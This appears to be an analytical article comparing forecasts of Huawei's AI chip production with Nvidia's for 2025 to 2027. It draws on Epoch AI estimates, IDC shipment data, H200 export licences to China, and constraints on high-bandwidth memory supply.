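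In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire agreed that bandwidth was a fair point to raise, but said the two companies' plans would put Nvidia four to eight times ahead on bandwidth too. However, the trend in total output may reverse if output is measured by bandwidth. Counting only chips with Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei's total bandwidth to rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028, while its total computing power stays near 1 percent of Nvidia's. The 2026 bandwidth figure is artificially low because it excludes the foreign memory and non-HBM memory that Huawei used that year. Even so, the growing gap that McGuire describes depends partly on his choice of TPP as the measure.

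Huawei is less competitive in software. Epoch AI judges that Nvidia's advantage is wider than the chips' specifications suggest, because customers get more of the theoretical speed with Nvidia's CUDA software than with Huawei's CANN. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

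That could change, and opponents of export controls have a good point here. If Chinese developers can't get enough Nvidia chips, they have a strong reason to make Ascend work, and Huawei learns from the faults they find. Huawei's chip design arm says software was the main obstacle but has improved over the past 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in The Register. DeepSeek has since released tools that make Ascend chips easier for others to use. Epoch AI still puts Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA and notes that Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can.

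### Huawei's lead in China

McGuire compares Huawei's output with that of Nvidia, which supplies most of the world, but Huawei sells mainly in China. In September 2026 Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. ServerNews reports that he based this on Huawei's own data and admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. The claim is plausible, since Nvidia had only just begun to ship small batches of H200s to China, and they brought in less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue. Xu acknowledged that Chinese chips were less powerful but said that customers could count on getting them.

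Xu also acknowledged that Huawei lacked the capacity to meet demand even within China, and that it would probably not threaten Nvidia abroad for some time. He and McGuire agree on this. Huawei can lead the Chinese market while leaving much of it unsupplied, and its lead reflects Nvidia's absence more than the number of chips Huawei makes.

ChinaTalk asked McGuire whether world output was the right comparison. He called the question fair and conceded that China might support one real competitor in the Chinese market if it gave its chips to a single company. China could therefore have a strong AI developer even with a small share of the world's computing power.

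McGuire replied that computing requirements are growing faster than Huawei's output. According to his article, the computing power used to train a leading model has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, it would grow almost eighteenfold between 2025 and 2027, while Huawei's total output would only triple in the high case.

### What became of the H200 sales

The White House plan to compete with Huawei in China depended on Beijing's cooperation. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, had backed the plan, but within days of Trump's announcement he doubted it would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, according to Bloomberg.

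The US rule of January 2026 also capped a company's sales to China at 50 percent of its US sales, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. If the cap counts chips, Nvidia would have had to sell 6 million in the United States before it could send 3 million to China, and McGuire expected Nvidia to make only 6.75 million in total. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) adds that exporters had to show that American customers would not lose supply and that their Chinese buyers had screening procedures.

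An export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed some sales, but "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had a US licence for up to 100,000 chips and had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

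On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that companies had sought licences to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the US government had approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). According to EconoTimes' list of buyers, at least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's, which leaves at most about 580,000 H200s. The records, dated 11 May, mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped".

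Most of the H200s only reached Hong Kong. About 600,000 were in storage there in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. That number is slightly more than the May records allow for, so Washington probably issued more licences later. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

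Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper chips (the family that includes the H200) to China for the quarter ending 25 October. If each chip sold for $25,000, that would be just under 100,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

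| | Chips |
|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million H200s |
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.44 million H200s and MI325Xs |
| Approved in the same period | 879,868, of which at most about 580,000 H200s |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 H200s |
| Received by several large Chinese companies | about 10,000 H200s each |

McGuire's figure of 3 million was a realistic guess at how many chips the companies would try to sell. Washington approved about a quarter of what they asked for, and Beijing then kept most of the H200s out, so China never got the boost he warned of. But by his arithmetic, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about nine-tenths of the TPP of Huawei's entire 2026 output in his median case, which shows how much Beijing was prepared to give up.

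This complicates both sides' arguments. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. China then won access to a much better chip and held most of those back too, which suggests that it does put independence from American suppliers first. Lifting US controls would also not have been enough to restore competition from Nvidia, because Beijing was by then protecting Huawei's market itself. A narrower version of ITIF's argument still holds, since years of American restrictions gave Beijing good reason to want that independence.

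Chinese companies had one other legal route to American chips. McGuire noted that the controls let them rent computing power from foreign data centres. The Commerce Department moved to block this on 16 November 2026 with a rule against remote access. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If the rule works, Chinese developers will depend even more on how many chips Huawei can make.

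## What the production figures show so far

Huawei made about twice as many AI chips in 2025 as McGuire assumed in his median case, and in 2026 it is probably making 50% more than that case assumed. But its share of computing power has stayed within the range he forecast.

| | McGuire's median case | McGuire's high case | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | | |
| Huawei, chips | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
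| Nvidia, chips | 4.5 million | 4.5 million | 4.5 million |
| Huawei's share of computing power | under 3% | 5% | 4.4–4.8% |
| **2026** | | | |
| Huawei, chips | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia, chips | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's share of computing power | 2% | 4% | 3.8%, at most 6% |
| **2027** | | | |
| Huawei, chips | 2 million | 4 million | none yet |
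| Nvidia, chips | 10.125 million | 10.125 million | none yet |
| Huawei's share of computing power | 1% | 2% | about 1% on Chinese HBM alone |

The later chip numbers are Epoch AI's production estimates. Huawei does not publish its output, so the other evidence is shipment counts by the market research firm IDC and press reports of Huawei's targets. These three sources measure slightly different things.

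### 2025: double the median case

IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000 from the supply of parts. IDC counted deliveries after the year ended, so the agreement between the two is good evidence that the total was near 800,000. The Commerce Department's ceiling of 200,000 was too low by a factor of four. McGuire's assumption of 800,000 chips, which he had called "very aggressive", was about right.

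His high case was still slightly too generous in computing power, because he assumed that every chip was a 910C. Huawei also made the single-die 910B, which counts here as half a 910C. For late 2024 and 2025 together, Epoch AI assumes 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. Applying that ratio to 800,000 chips gives about 536,000 910Cs and 264,000 910Bs. McGuire's own share of 5.3 percent implies a total for Nvidia of about 193 billion TPP, so:

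Huawei's total = (536,000 × 12,800) + (264,000 × 6,400) = 8.6 billion

Huawei's share = 8.6 ÷ 193 = 4.4 percent

The ratio covers part of 2024, when the older 910B was more common, so it probably overstates the 910B's share of 2025 output. SemiAnalysis's split, with 653,000 910Cs, gives 4.8 percent.

IDC's figures for Nvidia can't replace the 4.5 million in this calculation. IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China alone, which would be almost half of Nvidia's worldwide output. US rules barred Blackwell chips from China, and the older Hopper chips made up only about 900,000 of the 4.5 million. IDC must therefore have included weaker cards, smuggled chips or both.

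The IDC data help address one of McGuire's caveats, that he had left out other Chinese companies. Huawei accounted for only about half of the 1.65 million chips that Chinese companies shipped in 2025. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped about 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000 each. Even if all these chips had been as powerful as Huawei's, China's total would have been about 10 percent of Nvidia's, before adding Google's and AMD's chips to the American side.

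### How much of it was Chinese

Huawei produced more AI chips in 2025 than China could have made alone. In Epoch AI's model, every 910B and 910C made in late 2024 and 2025 used foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), either stockpiled or smuggled.

The origin of the compute dies is less certain. McGuire suspected that TSMC had made most or all of them, which fits the TSMC dies that TechInsights found in its 910C samples. TSMC also appears to have delivered enough dies for this to be possible. The 910Bs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate contain about 1.5 million dies. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used about 1.9 million, which is less than the lower estimate of TSMC's deliveries, 2 million.

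That shows only that TSMC could have supplied all the dies. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies for a million 910Cs in 2025, and Huawei may have used many of those instead.

The Ascend 950 is better evidence of what SMIC can do. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million of them in 2026, all with SMIC dies. Each chip uses two dies, so SMIC would have to deliver more than 2 million working dies. These are smaller than the 910C's, but their combined area would equal that of about 1.3 million 910C dies. If the estimate is right, SMIC can make large numbers of AI chips, though not very powerful ones.

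### Where the 2026 chips get their memory

Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips for 2026 is a model estimate, built by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM stockpiled before the ban |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

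The 950PR let Huawei get around the HBM shortage. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory common in phones, which the Chinese memory maker CXMT was already producing in volume. In a photo said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Because this memory is slower than HBM, Huawei aims the 950PR at the stage of inference where a model reads the user's prompt, which needs less memory traffic than writing the answer. The 750,000 figure is a reported Huawei shipping plan, which Epoch AI took from Tom's Hardware.

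For the 910C, Epoch AI estimates how much of the foreign stockpile was left. It starts with 13 million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes (GB) each and assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei:

Huawei's stockpile = 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB

Used by the end of 2025 = (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB

Chips from the remainder = 45 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB = 280,000 910Cs

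The 0.8 in the last two lines accounts for packaging losses. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because HBM smuggled in 2025 would have let Huawei save enough of its stockpile for that many chips in 2026. This older memory does not fit the 950DT, so Huawei would most likely use it in more 910Cs.

The estimates for smuggled memory are the weakest part of the model. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM to China, treated any unusual excess as smuggling, and converted it to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each. It calls the result highly speculative. Without any smuggling in either year, Huawei would produce about 1.27 million chips, with about 3.1 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

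The estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM depends on how quickly CXMT can expand. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of HBM wafers it starts each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only at the end of the year, that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, and that Huawei gets three-quarters of the memory. The two timing assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A faster expansion could therefore add hundreds of thousands of chips, while a delay could push most of the 950DTs into 2027.

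### Shipments and targets for 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, the same number Epoch AI estimated. The match adds only limited support for the estimate, because half of Epoch AI's total is itself a Huawei target. Huawei's reported ambitions had also grown since autumn 2025, when Bloomberg's sources described plans for enough dies to make at most 800,000 910Cs.

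Shipments in the first half of the year suggest the new target is realistic. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), citing IDC data seen by Reuters, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in China from January to June, compared with more than 300,000 a year earlier. To reach 1.5 million, it would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62 percent more than in the first. In 2025 its second-half shipments were up to 70 percent higher than in the first half, and a similar increase would bring the 2026 total to about 1.5 million.

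IDC's count, published in October, also casts some doubt on the claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators there in the first half, down 44 percent from a year earlier but still more than Huawei. Xu spoke in September and may have meant later months. IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's total or whether it included the B200 and B300, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, so the count cannot show whose chips added more computing power.

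Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said in September that the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", its name for systems like the CloudMatrix, to over 370 customers. If each had 384 chips, they would contain at least 384,000 in total, but Wang did not give their sizes, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

### Which 2026 forecasts came closest

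With 1.5 million chips, Huawei would be exactly halfway between McGuire's median and high cases by chip count, but closer to the median in computing power. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 660,000 in McGuire's median case and 1.3 million in his high case. Computing power is closer to the median because McGuire expected half the chips to be 910Cs, while Epoch AI estimates that less than a third are.

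Huawei's share is nevertheless close to McGuire's high case, because Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia is much lower than his. Epoch AI counts 23 million H100-equivalents from 5.9 million chips, while McGuire's assumptions imply about 32 million H100-equivalents. He expected more Nvidia chips and apparently counted the B300 at its 4-bit speed, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds. Dividing Epoch AI's figure for Huawei by McGuire's for Nvidia would give a share of only 2.7 percent.

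McGuire correctly predicted that Huawei's AI computing output would shrink as a share of Nvidia's. With Nvidia's chips counted at their 8-bit speeds in both years, the share fell from between 5 and 6 percent in 2025 to 3.8 percent in 2026, even though Huawei made almost twice as many chips. Using 4-bit speeds lowers both percentages, but the share still falls by about a third. McGuire was wrong to expect that, if his chip numbers were off, Huawei would probably make fewer chips than he estimated. Its production was well above his median case in both years.

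SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would have enough memory for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, but Huawei shipped about twice that many chips in the first six months. Huawei exceeded the forecast by finding other memory. SemiAnalysis had assumed no smuggled memory and discounted the slower kind that Huawei put in the 950PR. Its view of Chinese HBM has been more accurate, though China's HBM industry may have done slightly worse than it expected. The forecast implies 32 to 38 million gigabytes, while Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs, at 96 gigabytes each, would use only 23 million.

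The White House's figure of a "few million" 910Cs, by contrast, was too high. Three million 910Cs would equal 2.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output. Epoch AI expects only 430,000 of Huawei's chips to be 910Cs.

The Institute for Progress had collected estimates that put Huawei's AI chip output at 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, was still citing that range three months after Huawei's 950PR went on sale. The range now looks somewhat low, even allowing for the fact that the American total includes companies other than Nvidia.

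### What has changed for 2027

McGuire's 2027 forecast left out the Ascend 960, which was not due until the end of that year. In September 2026 Huawei moved the release forward. AsiaOne reports that the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, writes that the 960DT, the version for training, is three quarters early and that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up with demand.

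Nvidia may fall short of McGuire's estimate for 2027. Epoch AI cites reports that the racks for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, have been delayed to 2028. A Rubin successor makes up a fifth of the Nvidia chips in McGuire's 2027 total. Nvidia is also starting from a lower base if it made 5.9 million chips in 2026 instead of 6.75 million.

Huawei's earlier plans had each generation doubling the performance of the last, which would give the 960 a TPP of about 16,000. These changes would affect McGuire's high case as follows, with each row including the ones above it:

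| Change to the 2027 high case | Huawei's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.9% |
| Nvidia ships no Rubin Ultra chips | 2.3% |
| Half of Huawei's 4 million chips are 960s | 3.4% |
| Nvidia makes 8.85 million chips, 50 percent more than Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 3.9% |

In the median case the shares would be half as large. The gap between the two companies' best chips would also be smaller than McGuire's figure of seventeen times. If Rubin were still Nvidia's best chip when the 960 arrived, its TPP of 140,000 would be just under nine times the 960's.

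The 960's specifications might be better than that. Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, where its earlier plan implied fourfold, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work that takes account of the new schedule. Some of this improvement comes from designing the chips for lower-precision arithmetic, which will benefit customers only if their models can use it. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

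But these calculations assume 4 million chips, which is hard to believe given the memory supply. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, after supplying more than a quarter of that year's chips. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would rise from about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028, when it would reach roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. McGuire's median case has Huawei reaching about that level a year earlier, with 2 million 950s in 2027.

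Huawei could raise its output by using slower memory again, as it did in the 950PR. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in Huawei's earlier plans, but the new roadmap includes a 960PR, and if that chip also does without HBM, the estimate based on Chinese HBM will be too low. Smuggling could add more, but Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

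Extra memory does less each year to close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are getting more computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips deliver 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times as CXMT expands, but its advantage per gigabyte grows to about nine times, leaving it with about 100 times as much computing power.
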